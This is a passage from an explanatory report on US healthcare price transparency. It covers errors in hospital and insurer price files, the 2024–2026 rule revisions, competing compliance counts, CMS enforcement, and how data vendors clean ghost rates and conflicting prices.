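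| Insurer 1 | $19,599 | $23,545 | $102,369 |
| Insurer 2 | $2,537 | $56,695 | $88,559 |
| Insurer 3 | $61,515 | $14,306 | $98,995 |

If these prices are right, the table is valuable. Insurer 1 pays Hospital 3 more than five times as much as Hospital 1. At Hospital 2, Insurer 2 pays about four times as much as Insurer 3 for the same category of operation. An employer that saw this would have good reason to ask Insurer 2 why it pays so much more.

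The $2,537 could be a typing error or the result of an unusual contract, and the published data offer no way to tell which. Somebody may have dropped the last digit of $25,370, which would fit the rest of the column, or entered the price of one day in hospital as the price of the whole stay. If $2,537 is correct, an employer using Insurer 2 saves $54,158 on each patient who goes to Hospital 1 instead of Hospital 2. If the rate should be $25,370, it saves $31,325. If the true rate is above $56,695, the employer loses money by sending patients to Hospital 1.

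Errors like this do disproportionate damage because most people who search the files are looking for low prices, so they are especially likely to pick out prices that are low by mistake. One check is to compare the price with the hospital's own file, which should list the same contracted rate. Some companies that process the data already do this.

### Complaints about the hospital files

Hospital files were also hard to use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 16 organisations that used the files or knew them well. They included researchers, companies that collect the data, and representatives of insurers, employers and patients. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024) describes their experience before CMS imposed a standard layout. They had many of the same difficulties that the Congressional Research Service had with the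 insurers' files, though GAO acknowledges that 16 chosen organisations can't represent every user.

Many users had trouble finding the files, and one said that some hospitals asked for a password. Another found hospitals that had repeated the same data so often that the file was too large to download completely. Each hospital could choose its own layout, so one might list in columns what another listed in rows. Some hospitals left out the billing codes. Because hospitals describe the same service in different words, readers could not match one hospital's knee operation with another's without those codes. Other hospitals didn't make clear which insurer had agreed to which price.

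Some cells were blank or contained "n/a". A blank could mean that the hospital didn't offer the service, that it had no fixed dollar price for it, or that nobody had filled in the cell. A few prices were obviously wrong, such as knee replacements at more than $1 million.

Other complaints concerned the way hospitals charge. One hospital's price might cover a whole stay, another's a single day, and a third's only the basic procedure, with everything else billed separately. A price might or might not include the surgeon's fee. Even with tidy files, a reader would have to convert these prices into a common unit. One company multiplied daily prices by the average length of a stay, which it took from another source.

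More than three years after the hospital rule took effect, many of the 16 told GAO that these obstacles had prevented any large-scale, systematic use of the hospital files to compare or negotiate prices.

### The hospital repairs of 2024 and 2026

CMS dealt with the layout first. Since 1 July 2024, hospitals have had to use one of its templates and include facts that many had left out, such as whether a price applies to inpatients, outpatients or both. They must also put a link labelled "Price Transparency" in their home page footer. Two data companies told GAO that the link would help them, because a program can now find the files in the same place on every site. CMS also offers an online tool that hospitals can use to check their files for formatting mistakes before posting them.

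From January 2025, CMS required hospitals to give an "estimated allowed amount" wherever a contract set the price by percentage or formula. This was the average payment the hospital had received from that insurer for the service in the past. In the hospital files, at least, a reader who saw "60% of charges" would now also see roughly what that had come to in dollars.

The 2024 rules also made each hospital affirm in the file that its data were complete and accurate, which made it clearer that a blank cell meant the hospital had no price to report. Some of GAO's interviewees considered the affirmation a weak safeguard. GAO had similar doubts about the checks by the regulator, CMS, which looked at whether hospitals had filled in the required fields but had no assurance that the prices were right. CMS officials said they couldn't afford to verify every hospital's data. GAO suggested that CMS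 test a random sample, or the hospitals most likely to have errors, and the health department agreed to assess whether the data were good enough to use.

HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, reports in *Healthcare Price Transparency News* that the 2026 revision replaced the estimates with figures from actual payments. The switch from an average to a median matters when complications make one patient's care far more expensive than the others'. If an insurer paid $20,000 for each of nine patients and $200,000 for a tenth, the median is $20,000, but the average is $38,000, which the insurer didn't pay for any of them. Hospitals must also give the number of payments, so readers can see whether the figures come from ten patients or a thousand.

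Hospitals must also give their national provider number, and CMS has enforced this requirement and the new attestation since 1 April 2026. Anyone comparing a hospital's file with an insurer's can now match the two by number instead of guessing from names. The attestation extends the 2024 affirmation. It names a person and includes confirmation that the hospital has given a dollar figure for every rate that can have one, which hospitals had often avoided doing. CMS (2025) said the whole revision would make prices easy to compare across hospitals.

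### The new insurer rule

Congress tried to improve the insurers' files before the departments did. The House passed the Lower Costs, More Transparency Act in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2024), but it did not become law. The bill would have limited files to "an appropriate size", required an attestation, and made insurers publish a yearly summary that ordinary spreadsheet software could open. An employer with no programmer could have used that summary. The Congressional Research Service warned that a size limit might spread the same data over more files.

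The departments published their own proposal in December 2025 and the final rule on 5 October 2026. HHS's *New Regulations Make It Easier to Find, Compare, and Report Healthcare Pricing* (2026) promises "more reliable, accessible, and actionable information". The main changes are these.

| | Original rule | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule and plans, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost rates | Insurers list every rate | Insurers leave out services a provider is unlikely to perform | Fewer ghost rates |
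| Posting of rates inside and outside the network | Monthly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Attestation by executives | None | None | Executives must vouch for the data |
| Prices outside the network | Insurers omit a provider's service with fewer than 20 claims | Threshold falls to 11 claims | Wider disclosure |
| Drug price file | Required, but with patchy enforcement | Left for later | Data structure due around May 2027; first files in December 2027, then monthly |

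The proposal told insurers to judge from a provider's specialty whether the provider was likely to perform a service. This gives insurers some discretion, and a careless or self-interested insurer could delete real prices along with ghost rates. The departments therefore proposed two extra files that would let outsiders check. The first, which DLA Piper's *New proposed rule to update price transparency requirements for health plans* (2026) calls a taxonomy file, shows how the insurer matches specialties to services. The second, a utilization file listed in IFEBP's *Departments Extend Comment Period for Proposed Rule on Transparency in Coverage* (2025), shows the services for which the insurer has paid each provider. A researcher could use the second file to filter the prices independently, for example by removing psychiatrists' rates for heart surgery if no psychiatrist has ever been paid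 for it.

Two other proposals addressed duplication and lost history. Insurers would report rates by network of doctors and hospitals rather than by plan. Many employers' plans share a network, so an insurer with 1,800 plans and ten networks could publish each network's prices once instead of repeating them for every plan. A change log would identify what was new in each update, so a researcher could follow a price over time without storing and comparing every old file. If the final rule carries over both proposals, the files should shrink a great deal, though nobody will know by how much until insurers post them. McCrear reports that the new regulations aim to cut duplicate and unnecessary information.

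Quarterly posting saves insurers work and leaves users fewer broken links to repair, but published prices can be up to three months out of date. The proposal would also have made files easier to find, with a link at the foot of the insurer's home page and a small text file that programs could read to locate the price files. CMS had already required the home page link from hospitals.

The attestation is the clearest departure from the proposal. *CMS finalizes price transparency overhaul for payers* (Emerson, 2026) reports that the final rule requires executives to vouch for the accuracy of the data. Cynthia Fisher, the founder of the campaign group PatientRightsAdvocate.org, complained in January that hospital leaders had to sign for their data but insurance executives didn't. She told Bloomberg Law that a signature would help the government pursue insurers under the False Claims Act, the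 federal law against defrauding the government.

Emerson also reports that the final rule widens the disclosure of out-of-network prices. The minimum number of claims matters most for rare and expensive treatments, such as bone marrow transplants. Few patients have them, so a minimum of 20 claims can hide the prices that are highest and vary most. A lower minimum reveals more of these prices, at some risk to the privacy of patients in very small groups.

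Drug prices will take longer. The departments planned to start designing the data structure in November 2026, and insurers should publish the first files that use it in December 2027, seven years after the original rule required them.

The proposal gave insurers 12 months from the final rule to comply, which would mean October 2027. Hospitals had about five months to prepare for their latest revision. Fisher argued that the departments could publish the new technical format without waiting for a final rule. *Trump administration revamps insurer price transparency reporting* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that employers welcomed the final version, while insurers had reasons to like some parts and dislike others. At the launch, Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, threatened to find and fine companies that break the rules, according to NCPA's *Administration unveils final rule on health care pricing transparency*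 (2026).

### What the hospital files looked like in October 2026

The hospital revision has been in force long enough for researchers to study its results. *First Look at New Hospital Price Transparency Provisions*, by Claxton, Cotter and colleagues, examines rates for two common types of hospital admission in several local markets. The researchers work with the Peterson-KFF Health System Tracker, which follows US health spending, and used hospital data that the company Turquoise Health had collected.

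They found that CMS's instructions had become clearer and more precise with each version of the rule. For example, many contracts pay a hospital a percentage of Medicare's price. The government sets that price in advance, so a hospital can usually calculate the dollar amount before treatment. The guidance now makes clear that hospitals should do this, so more of these rates ought to appear in dollars.

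Hospitals use the same field for two kinds of dollar figure. One is a final rate, the full amount the insurer will pay. The other is a base rate, which the hospital and insurer adjust later by a percentage or formula that nobody can work out before treatment. Suppose Hospital A enters a base rate of $25,000 that usually ends up at $33,000, and Hospital B enters a final rate of $30,000. A program that sorts by price will put Hospital A first, although Hospital B is usually $3,000 cheaper. To tell the two kinds of rate apart, a user has to check other fields, including notes that hospitals write in their own words. Claxton and colleagues could do this fairly easily for a few rates, but consider it difficult for any systematic analysis, which is what machine-readable files are for.

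The second problem is that one contract can appear as several rates for the same hospital, insurer and plan. This happens most often when an insurer pays a set sum for a certain number of days and a daily rate after that. Suppose the contract pays $30,000 for the first five days and $4,000 for each further day, so an eight-day stay costs $42,000. The file may list the $30,000 and the $4,000 as separate rates. Software that picks the lowest price will then report $4,000, though no stay costs less than $30,000. The average of the two rates, $17,000, is also too low for any stay.

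An attestation wouldn't prevent either mistake, because both figures are in the contract and the hospital's chief executive could truthfully sign a file that contains them. An auditor who compared the file with the contract would also find that they matched.

Claxton and colleagues think CMS may be able to solve the second problem with further guidance on how to record such contracts. A separate field for base rates would help with the first. Some differences will remain because CMS has no authority over how hospitals set their prices, as its officials told GAO in 2024. It can require all hospitals to fill in the same template, but some may still charge by the day and others by the stay.

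## How many hospitals comply, and why do the counts differ?

A standard template helps readers only if hospitals fill it in and post it. In February 2023, two counts of hospitals complying with the rule were published eight days apart. PatientRightsAdvocate.org, Cynthia Fisher's campaign group, reviewed 2,000 hospitals and judged 24.5% fully compliant, according to Axios' *A quarter of hospitals in full compliance with transparency rule* (2023). CMS checked 600 and reported 70%. The American Hospital Association (AHA) compared the two figures and warned against relying on "flawed analysis by third parties that have their own agenda".

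Much of the gap comes from how each group defined compliance. CMS tested only the requirements that anyone could check on a hospital's website. It did not mark down a file that said "not applicable" beside an insurer's price for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, because the hospital might not offer that surgery. PatientRightsAdvocate.org wanted every required field completed. Its *Third Semi-Annual Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* noted that other reviews might check only whether a file has the right categories.

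### Posting a file, filling it in and getting the prices right

The counts nearly agree on how many hospitals post a file. CMS found one at 51% of the hospitals it sampled in early 2021 and at 93% in late 2022. The health department's Inspector General checked 100 hospitals in early 2023 and found five without a file (HHS OIG, *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, 2024). Even PatientRightsAdvocate.org, the strictest counter, found in February 2024 that only 4.4% of hospitals had no usable file (Becker's Hospital Review, *34.5% of hospitals complying with price transparency rule, report says*). Turquoise Health, a data company, had a lower figure, counting files from 6,357 of about 7,300 active hospitals, or 87%, at the end of 2023 (HealthExec, *US healthcare enters 2024 with transparency momentum to build on*, 2024).

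The Inspector General's and CMS's estimates match on how many hospitals posted a file but differ on how many posted one that met the requirements. The Inspector General's auditors sampled 30 of the 375 hospitals owned by the three largest chains and 70 of the other 5,504. Three of the 30 and 34 of the 70 broke the rule. Scaling each group's rate to its full size gives 2,711 noncompliant hospitals, or 46% of the audit's population. Because the sample was small, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 55%. The same scaling implies that 93% of hospitals had posted a file, the same as CMS's figure, but that only 57% had a file that met all 11 requirements the auditors tested. A few months earlier, CMS had put the share at 82% using its own criteria.

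CMS objected that the audit had given hospitals in chains a weight of 30%, when about 70% of American hospitals belong to a health system. That objection seems mistaken. Hospitals from the three chains made up 30% of the sample, but the estimate gave them a weight of 6%, their actual share of hospitals. Weighting the chains at 30% and other hospitals at 70% would have produced a failure rate of 37%. CMS had a better point about hospital size. Small hospitals told the auditors that they lacked the resources to comply, so an average for all hospitals hides a large difference between big and small ones. But that also counts against CMS's own compliance estimate of 70%, because its 2022 sample left out hospitals with 30 beds or fewer.

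The Inspector General's 11 requirements also varied in importance. Among the 70 hospitals outside the big chains, 21 had not updated their file within a year, 19 had not given negotiated rates by insurer and plan, and 17 had not named the file in the required way. A wrong file name counts as non-compliance just as much as missing negotiated rates, although the wrong name is only a nuisance and the rates are the information employers most want.

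All-or-nothing tests also produce low compliance rates because a hospital that misses one requirement fails. If every hospital had a 90% chance of meeting each of 11 independent requirements, only about 31% would meet them all (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). The actual pass rate is higher because failures cluster, since a hospital with no file fails every requirement. Still, a strict reviewer can truthfully report that most hospitals break the rule even when most files contain most of the required information.

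Studies in medical journals tend to look for the prices of a few services, and they report some of the lowest compliance rates. *Usability of Health Care Price Transparency Data in the United States* examined 75 main hospitals in Florida and found that 67 had a file, but only 39 of the files contained information such as insurers' prices. *One-Tenth of the Top 50 Pediatric Orthopedic Hospitals Provide Compliant Price Transparency* looked for the prices of 15 common procedures and found that one-tenth of the hospitals complied. *Tennessee hospital noncompliance with price transparency legislation for 8 common laboratory tests* reported a noncompliance rate of 97.2%.

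| Who counted | When | Hospitals | Posted a file | File met the tests applied | Met the whole rule, as tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Early 2021 | 235 | 51% | 30% | 27% |
| CMS | Late 2022 | 600 | 93% | 82% | 70% |
| HHS OIG | Early 2023 | 100, scaled to 5,879 | 93% | 57% | 54% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org, in Becker's Hospital Review | February 2024 | 2,000 | 96% | Not given | 34.5% |
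| PatientRightsAdvocate.org, in WFTV | September 2026 | 2,000 | Not given | Not given | 49.4% |

The table has no column for correct prices because these counts don't measure whether prices are correct. The Tennessee study came closest, by comparing the prices each hospital published for the same service in different places, such as its price file and online estimator. A hospital's own sources differed by $101.30 on average and by as much as $1,012.40, for laboratory tests. When two prices conflict, at least one must be wrong or out of date, but the comparison can't show which.

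### The PatientRightsAdvocate.org reports

PatientRightsAdvocate.org has reviewed hospital compliance more often than anyone else. The table shows the results of each review alongside the changes CMS had made since the previous report. The figures up to July 2023 come from the group's *Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* (2023).

| Report | Fully compliant | What had changed since the last report |
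|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 5.6% | The rule was six months old |
| February 2022 | 14.3% | Maximum fine rose from about $100,000 to $2 million a year |
| August 2022 | 16.0% | First two fines |
| February 2023 | 24.5% | CMS offered a voluntary template |
| July 2023 | 36.0% | CMS stepped up its reviews and set fixed deadlines for corrections |
| February 2024 | 34.5% | Total fines reached 14 |
| November 2024 | 21.1% | CMS made its template compulsory |
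| September 2026 | 49.4% | Dollar estimates, named officials, more than 500 warnings |

The group began with a random sample of 500 hospitals, expanded to 1,000 and then 2,000, and by 2023 was focusing on the largest health systems. Small changes between reports, especially the early ones, may therefore reflect which hospitals it looked at.

The fall to 21.1% in 2024 was too big to explain that way. In *Just 21% of U.S. hospitals complying with federal price transparency rule*, the group said that 449 of the 689 hospitals compliant in February, about two-thirds, had become non-compliant nine months later. Some probably lost the status because CMS had made its template compulsory in July, and a file that satisfied the old rule could fail the new one. Colorado HCPF, the state's health care finance department, gave a similar reason when the state's hospitals' scores dropped after a later federal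 revision.

The *Eighth Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* (2026) gives the latest figure, 49.4%, the highest the group has recorded. WFTV's *New report finds 62% of Florida hospitals comply with price disclosure laws* gives the count as 988 of 2,000 hospitals. Only 360, or 18%, gave prices in dollars for at least half of the items in their files. Many of the rest gave percentages or formulas, and the group says that in most such cases the hospital did not supply the other information needed to work out a price. A hospital can comply fully without being in that 18%, because the rule allows a formula where no dollar figure can be calculated in advance.

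### Warnings and fines

From 2021 to 2023, CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals and took action against 1,287 of them. Of those cases, 851 began in 2023, after CMS hired a contractor and bought a new tracking system. GAO counts everything CMS does about one hospital's breach as a single action, whereas CMS would count a warning, a request for a corrective plan and a fine as three. Published totals can therefore differ even when they cover the same cases.

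Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed hospitals were breaking the rule, but that share can't be applied to all hospitals because CMS mostly reviewed those the public had complained about. Hospitals with 300 or more beds are 14% of the total but accounted for 31% of the actions, and CMS officials told GAO that the public may be more likely to complain about them. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds accounted for 42%, the largest share. About a third of the closed cases concerned hospitals with no file, and another 35% concerned files missing some or all of the negotiated rates.

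CMS fined 14 hospitals a total of just over $4 million in those three years. The HHS Inspector General blamed the weak early enforcement on a staff shortage. It has since closed all three of its recommendations, including one that CMS review the hospitals that failed the audit.

The Trump administration has been sending many more warnings. CMS wrote to 519 hospitals between April and early June 2026, according to *Price Transparency Enforcement* by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. CMS issued one fine in that period, bringing the total since June 2022 to 28. The firm calculates that 2.24% of warnings have led to a fine. The true share is probably lower, because the firm counts only about 1,249 warnings, fewer than the number of cases GAO found by the end of 2023.

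PatientRightsAdvocate.org still put the total at 28 in September. The process is slow, so this doesn't show that the new warnings were empty. Slater (2026) explains in *CMS, HHS Demand that Hospitals Post Prices or Face Penalties* that a hospital normally has 90 days to correct its file after a warning, and then 45 days to submit a plan if CMS asks for one. A hospital warned at the start of April could hardly have been fined before mid-August.

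Warnings are also a poor measure of how much hospitals are hiding. Associated Press' *Hospitals warned to provide more price information or face fines* (2026) reports that the list of warned hospitals included MD Anderson, the large cancer centre in Houston, which said it had formatted a date incorrectly and quickly fixed it. A hospital that withheld every negotiated rate could appear on the same list.

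In October 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, also warned two dozen large hospital operators by letter that incomplete or misleading price disclosures could break consumer protection law (Hughes, 2026, *FTC escalates price transparency crackdown with warning letters to hospitals*). This could matter for accuracy, because a file with every field filled in can still mislead. The FTC refused to name the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether those hospitals improve. CMS does publish the name of each hospital it acts against, and the outcome, in *Hospital Price Transparency Enforcement Activities and Outcomes*.

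### Nobody checks the prices

GAO mainly criticized CMS for checking whether fields were filled in rather than whether prices were correct. CMS usually asked about accuracy only when a complaint alleged something egregious or a file was mostly blank. As of GAO's October 2024 report, CMS had never fined a hospital for inaccurate or incomplete data. CMS officials cited the cost of checking and said the law doesn't require them to guarantee accuracy. They also don't know every insurer a hospital contracts with, so they can't easily tell when one is missing.

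These are fair reasons for not checking everything, but GAO had suggested checking only a sample. Two other CMS programmes already pick providers at random and check the providers' reports against their records. CMS could do the same with prices, or compare hospitals' files with insurers' files and investigate where the two disagree most. Random checks would also give hospitals that weren't picked a reason to be careful, because they might be picked next time.

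Sampling is affordable because its precision depends on how many prices the auditor checks and hardly at all on the size of the file. Suppose an auditor picks 100 prices at random from a hospital's file, compares them with the contracts, and finds 10 wrong. The error rate for the whole file is probably between 5% and 18%, whether it holds ten thousand prices or ten million. Employers could also use this estimate to decide how much to rely on the file, since errors in a quarter of prices halved its value in the earlier example of the two hospitals.

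The health department accepted GAO's recommendation but said only that CMS "may" carry out an assessment, and CMS officials said their enforcement would keep focusing on required fields. Hospital files must now name an official whom CMS can hold responsible for a wrong price, but CMS would still have to find the wrong price first.

### What the hospitals say

Hospitals fought the rule in court before it took effect and lost every challenge, according to PatientRightsAdvocate.org's *Semi-Annual Hospital Compliance Report* (2022). The AHA now says it supports transparency but thinks the current system fails. In a 2026 fact sheet, it complains that hospitals spend heavily on several separate federal and state requirements, including the federal No Surprises Act, which entitles uninsured patients to an estimate before treatment. It also objects that CMS changes the file requirements almost every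 year, so readers can't learn to use one version before the next arrives.

The association's most substantial objection is that the files list rates for individual services but leave out the rules insurers use to calculate payments from those rates. It would rather strengthen the databases in which some states collect insurers' actual payments, and have insurers send patients a personal estimate before scheduled care. Congress has already required that estimate, but the government hasn't put the requirement into effect.

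Hospitals had requested some of the yearly changes they complain about, which weakens that complaint. Those in the Inspector General's sample asked for a standard template, and CMS then imposed one. The complaint about payment rules is stronger, and is consistent with what Claxton and colleagues found when they tried to compare base rates with final ones. The median payments that CMS has required since January should help, but they describe payments for past patients and don't show the rules behind them.

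Independent evidence supports the claim about cost. *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations* (Hao, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,464 hospitals from early 2022 to late 2023. Hospitals that treated fewer patients from racial minorities were about 25% more likely to become compliant in any given quarter than those that treated the most. The researchers suspect that hospitals serving poorer patients have less money to spend on compliance, and warn that fines could make this worse.

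They also tested whether hospitals break the rule to hide high prices. Insurers have to publish the same rates, so the researchers could look up what non-compliant hospitals charged for ten cancer operations. Compliant hospitals had higher average fees for six of the ten. For prostate removal, they charged $9,594, compared with $7,917 at non-compliant hospitals. This is evidence against concealment as the main reason for non-compliance, at least for those operations, though some hospitals may still have been hiding high prices.

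### What made compliance rise?

CMS attributes most of the early improvement to its enforcement and to the larger maximum fine, which took effect in January 2022. Its evidence is one measurement before the change and one after, with no comparison group of unaffected hospitals. The improvement could also reflect the nearly two years hospitals had to build their files, CMS's webinars, and press attention. In PatientRightsAdvocate.org's reports, compliance barely changed in the first half of 2022, even though the maximum fine was already 20 times higher, and rose faster after CMS issued its first fines. This is consistent with hospitals responding more to actual fines than to the threat of them, but the group doubled its sample over those months, so the timing is weak evidence. The first two hospitals CMS fined did post what the group called "exemplary files".

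An insurer's maximum fine grows with the number of members affected, so one with a million members risks $100 million a day, while no hospital risks more than $5,500. Nearly all insurers have posted files, which *Understanding health care price variation* attributes to the heavier fine. Insurers are also far fewer than hospitals, and most insurers have larger legal and technical departments, which may explain some of the difference in compliance. The large fine for posting nothing got files posted but didn't make them usable, since analysts needed special software to open them.

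Compliance with the template fell when it became compulsory, then more than doubled in under two years. PatientRightsAdvocate.org's announcement, *Majority of Hospitals Still Noncompliant with Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, attributes the latest rise largely to CMS's clearer technical specifications, published answers to questions, and outreach. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *More than half of hospitals still not fully compliant with price transparency*, credits increased enforcement. Both explanations are plausible, but the figures can't distinguish between them, because PatientRightsAdvocate.org published no count using the same measure between the end of 2024 and September 2026. During that gap, CMS also began enforcing the requirement to name a responsible official, on 1 April 2026, and began sending the 519 letters the same month.

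CMS could measure the effect of its monthly reviews on hospitals' compliance at little extra cost. It could choose some of the hospitals it reviews by lottery, then check a few months later whether they had improved more than hospitals that were in the lottery but not chosen.

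## Who turns the price files into something people can use?

A hospital or insurer can follow every rule and still publish a file that few patients could read. The departments that wrote the insurer rule knew this in 2020. They wanted patients to benefit most but expected software developers and other third parties to compile the prices and present them more simply, according to the Congressional Research Service. Alex Azar, the health secretary at the time, later described the idea as "getting the data soup out there" so that others could build tools to use it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Trump, Biden admin policy heads agree*.

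Companies did build the tools, but mostly for hospitals, insurers and other businesses.

### The companies and their customers

Turquoise Health, which collects both hospitals' and insurers' files, has more than 280 customers. They include ten of the 25 largest American health systems, four of the five national insurers, nine of the ten largest drug companies and six of the ten largest insurance brokers (Fierce Healthcare's *Turquoise Health raises $40M to power healthcare contracts, payments*). Payerset, which supplied the Dallas prices, does similar work. Handl Health sells mainly to the employer market and compares prices across insurers' networks. The research firm Mathematica offers PricePrism, whose users include the hospital group MaineHealth.

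Hospitals and insurers pay mainly for help in bargaining with each other. In WBHM's *Hospitals are posting prices for patients. It's mostly industry using the data*, Turquoise executive Marcus Dorstel calls contract negotiation the top use of the data. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Minnesota uses the data to make sure it isn't paying some hospitals and doctors much more than others, and doctors use it to ask for raises. In HFMA's *Transparency in Coverage proposed rule aims to make price files more usable* (2026), Turquoise's Carol Skenes says that often only one side used to bring the data to negotiations, but now both commonly bring much the same figures. She adds that hospital executives want to know how their rates compare with those of similar hospitals, in a form they can use within ten minutes, rather than rows of prices.

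Turquoise Health says in its *Resources Hub* that its software saved UNC Health, a North Carolina hospital group, about $2 million in one negotiation. That is the seller's own account, and the software also organises the hospital group's contracts, so the price files may account for only part of the saving. Still, a customer with millions at stake can easily justify a fee that no patient would pay.

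### From 11,000 files to one price

John Hargraves and Jason Hines of the Health Care Cost Institute, a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how much the price of childbirth varies in Pennsylvania. They report in *Leveraging Transparency in Coverage (TiC) Data for Health Care Price Analysis* (2026) that just eight insurers in the state had more than 11,000 files, with 30 billion rows, or 1.6 terabytes. The institute worked with Gigasheet, a company that had already collected and processed the files.

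The first job is to find every file, download it and keep track of monthly versions. The second is to unpack the nested entries into a table and delete duplicates.

The next step is to remove ghost rates, which are prices for services the listed providers are unlikely to perform. In *High prevalence of ghost rates in transparency in coverage data*, Muhlestein (2025) uses records of paid claims to learn which kinds of provider perform each service, then checks whether each doctor has billed for the service before or has a specialty that makes it likely. Because insurers publish rates for groups of providers, he discards a group's rate only if nobody in the group is likely to perform the service. This removed 91.8% of 3.4 billion rates across 61 insurers. The share ranged from 12.6% to 97.3% at individual insurers, so an analyst can't assume that the same proportion of every insurer's rates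 are ghost rates.

*Transparency in Cost Data*, from Georgia's state claims database (APCD), applied a stricter test. It classed a published rate as a ghost rate unless claims showed that the provider had performed the service for that insurer's members, and 97.65% of rates failed. That test will discard real rates for new doctors and rare treatments, but Muhlestein's will keep some rates for surgeons who never do a given operation.

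The analyst then has to work out who the providers are. Hargraves and Hines matched provider numbers to the federal register to get each one's specialty and address, kept only hospitals that could plausibly deliver babies, and used tax numbers to group hospitals under their owners. They also combined different names for the same insurer. Some insurers had put extra zeros at the front of billing codes, so identical services didn't match until the researchers removed the zeros.

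Finally, the prices need a common unit. Hargraves and Hines dropped percentages whose base was unclear. They also dropped daily rates, because the files don't give the length of a stay. The remaining prices broadly agreed with the institute's earlier estimates from insurance claims. This agreement is good evidence that careful cleaning can recover real market prices, at least for a common service in a single state.

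### Choosing between rival rates

Even after all this, an insurer may list several prices for one service with no way to tell them apart. Turquoise scored 97 insurers and found that at least half the rates conflicted in this way at 28 of them (Becker's *Payer price transparency scores reveal wide data quality gaps*). The share of conflicting rates was 57% at Aetna but 6% at UnitedHealthcare and Cigna, according to Healthcare Brew's *Health plan price transparency needs work* (2025).

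The hospital's own file often doesn't settle the matter, because its prices differ from the insurer's. Trilliant Health's *The Majority of Hospital and Health Plan Reported Rates Diverge* (2026) compared hospital and insurer files for Aetna and UnitedHealthcare at 450 hospitals. For eight kinds of inpatient stay, the prices matched exactly in 9% of cases and came within 10% of each other in about half. In 17.9% of cases, the hospital's figure was less than half the insurer's or more than one and a half times as high. For a colonoscopy with a biopsy at Legacy Emanuel Medical Center, the insurer listed $6,707 and the hospital $203. Some mismatches may arise only because one side posted last year's contract and the other this year's.

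Turquoise resolves such conflicts by scoring each candidate price and publishing the one with the highest score (Turquoise Health's *Clear rates data*). A price gets the top score of 5 if the hospital's and insurer's files agree within a set margin, and 4 if it passes checks against Medicare's price and real claims. Percentages and daily rates score 3 if the dollar figure Turquoise calculates from them looks plausible and 2 if it doesn't. The company leaves out anything that scores lower. Where the files have no usable rate, Turquoise can estimate one from other prices (Turquoise Health's *Clear Rates Methodology*).

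When Turquoise Health judges that two prices agree, it now selects the higher. If a hospital lists $30,000 and the insurer lists $29,000, and Turquoise treats those as agreeing, its customers will see $30,000. This rule is reasonable, but so is taking the lower price or the average. A buyer who compares this year's figures with those from before the change could mistake the new rule's effect for a small price rise.

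### One back operation, two medians

The choice of which ghost rates to remove can matter far more. The data company Denniston Data looked up what five insurers in New York City had agreed to pay for a lumbar discectomy, an operation to remove part of a damaged disc in the lower back. The median was about $1,500 across all listed providers and $8,250 across only those who regularly perform and bill for the operation (THA's *Making Dollars & Sense from Transparency in Coverage MRFs*).

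If an insurer offered a surgeon $4,000, the offer would look generous at more than two and a half times the first median, but it is less than half the second. Filtering by specialty, the most common method, wouldn't fully fix this, because it would keep an orthopaedic surgeon who operates only on knees and might drop a sports medicine doctor who does operate on backs. Denniston sells finer filtering and sponsored the article, so it had a strong incentive to pick a dramatic example. The direction of the error is still plausible, because insurers' standard fees are often lower than the fees specialists negotiate.

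A federal appeals court has since ruled on the same data-cleaning choice. The No Surprises Act uses the median of an insurer's contracted rates as a benchmark in payment disputes over certain out-of-network care. Federal rules had required insurers to include ghost rates in that median. On 11 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the requirement and called the resulting benchmarks "artificially low" (Klapper, Dardano and colleagues, 2026, *Ghost Rates Under the No Surprises Act*). Six judges dissented, partly because they thought it impractical to screen rates by whether providers had used them.

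### Who can get the cleaned data?

Employers have been slower than hospitals and insurers to use the prices, even though many of them pay the bills. *Leveraging Health Care Price Transparency* (2026), from PBGH, a group that represents large purchasers of health care, reports better compliance but "limited uptake". Many employers will only see the data through a broker or benefits adviser. Trilliant wants regulators to make employer health plans consult the prices before they choose a hospital network. Trilliant sells health care analysis and would benefit from such a rule, but it is right that the disclosure mandates don't require anyone to consult the prices.

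Vendors disclose less about their own prices than hospitals now must. Turquoise invites potential buyers of its cleaned rates to request a demonstration. Its free service lets one person search rates but not download them, and the validated rates come with a paid plan (Turquoise Health's *Plans to power your growth*). As a rough comparison, the Health Care Cost Institute's *2021 Data Access Pricing* (2021) lists a year's access to its insurance claims at $45,000 for research teams. Claims data is a different product that shows what insurers paid, and it may cost more than cleaned rates.

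Researchers have done better. Turquoise gives academics free data, and Trilliant gives everyone its cleaned copy of the hospital files, which holds about 7.3 billion negotiated rates (Trilliant Health's *Meet Oria*). A University of Minnesota project will give researchers and policymakers access to many large insurers' prices, according to the Peterson Center on Healthcare's *Insights from a Discussion of Transparency in Coverage Data* (2025). Virginia is already using insurers' files to compare its Medicaid payments with private ones.

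Patients have gained the least. Price comparison tools exist, including one in New York City that runs on Turquoise's data, but Zack Cooper, a health economist at Yale, told KFF Health News that "there's no evidence that patients use this information". Muhlestein doubts that patients or unsophisticated employers will ever readily use the insurers' files, and thinks the government should design them for analysts.

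### Does private cleaning hide public data again?

The Congressional Research Service warns that the growing reliance on vendors could undo some of the transparency the rules created. If a company keeps its data-cleaning methods secret, readers can't reproduce its results or see which choices produced them, and independent users face a new barrier.

The files become harder to get over time because insurers remove old ones. Georgia's analysts couldn't get those from 2024 and 2025. A vendor that saved these once-public files may now have the only copies.

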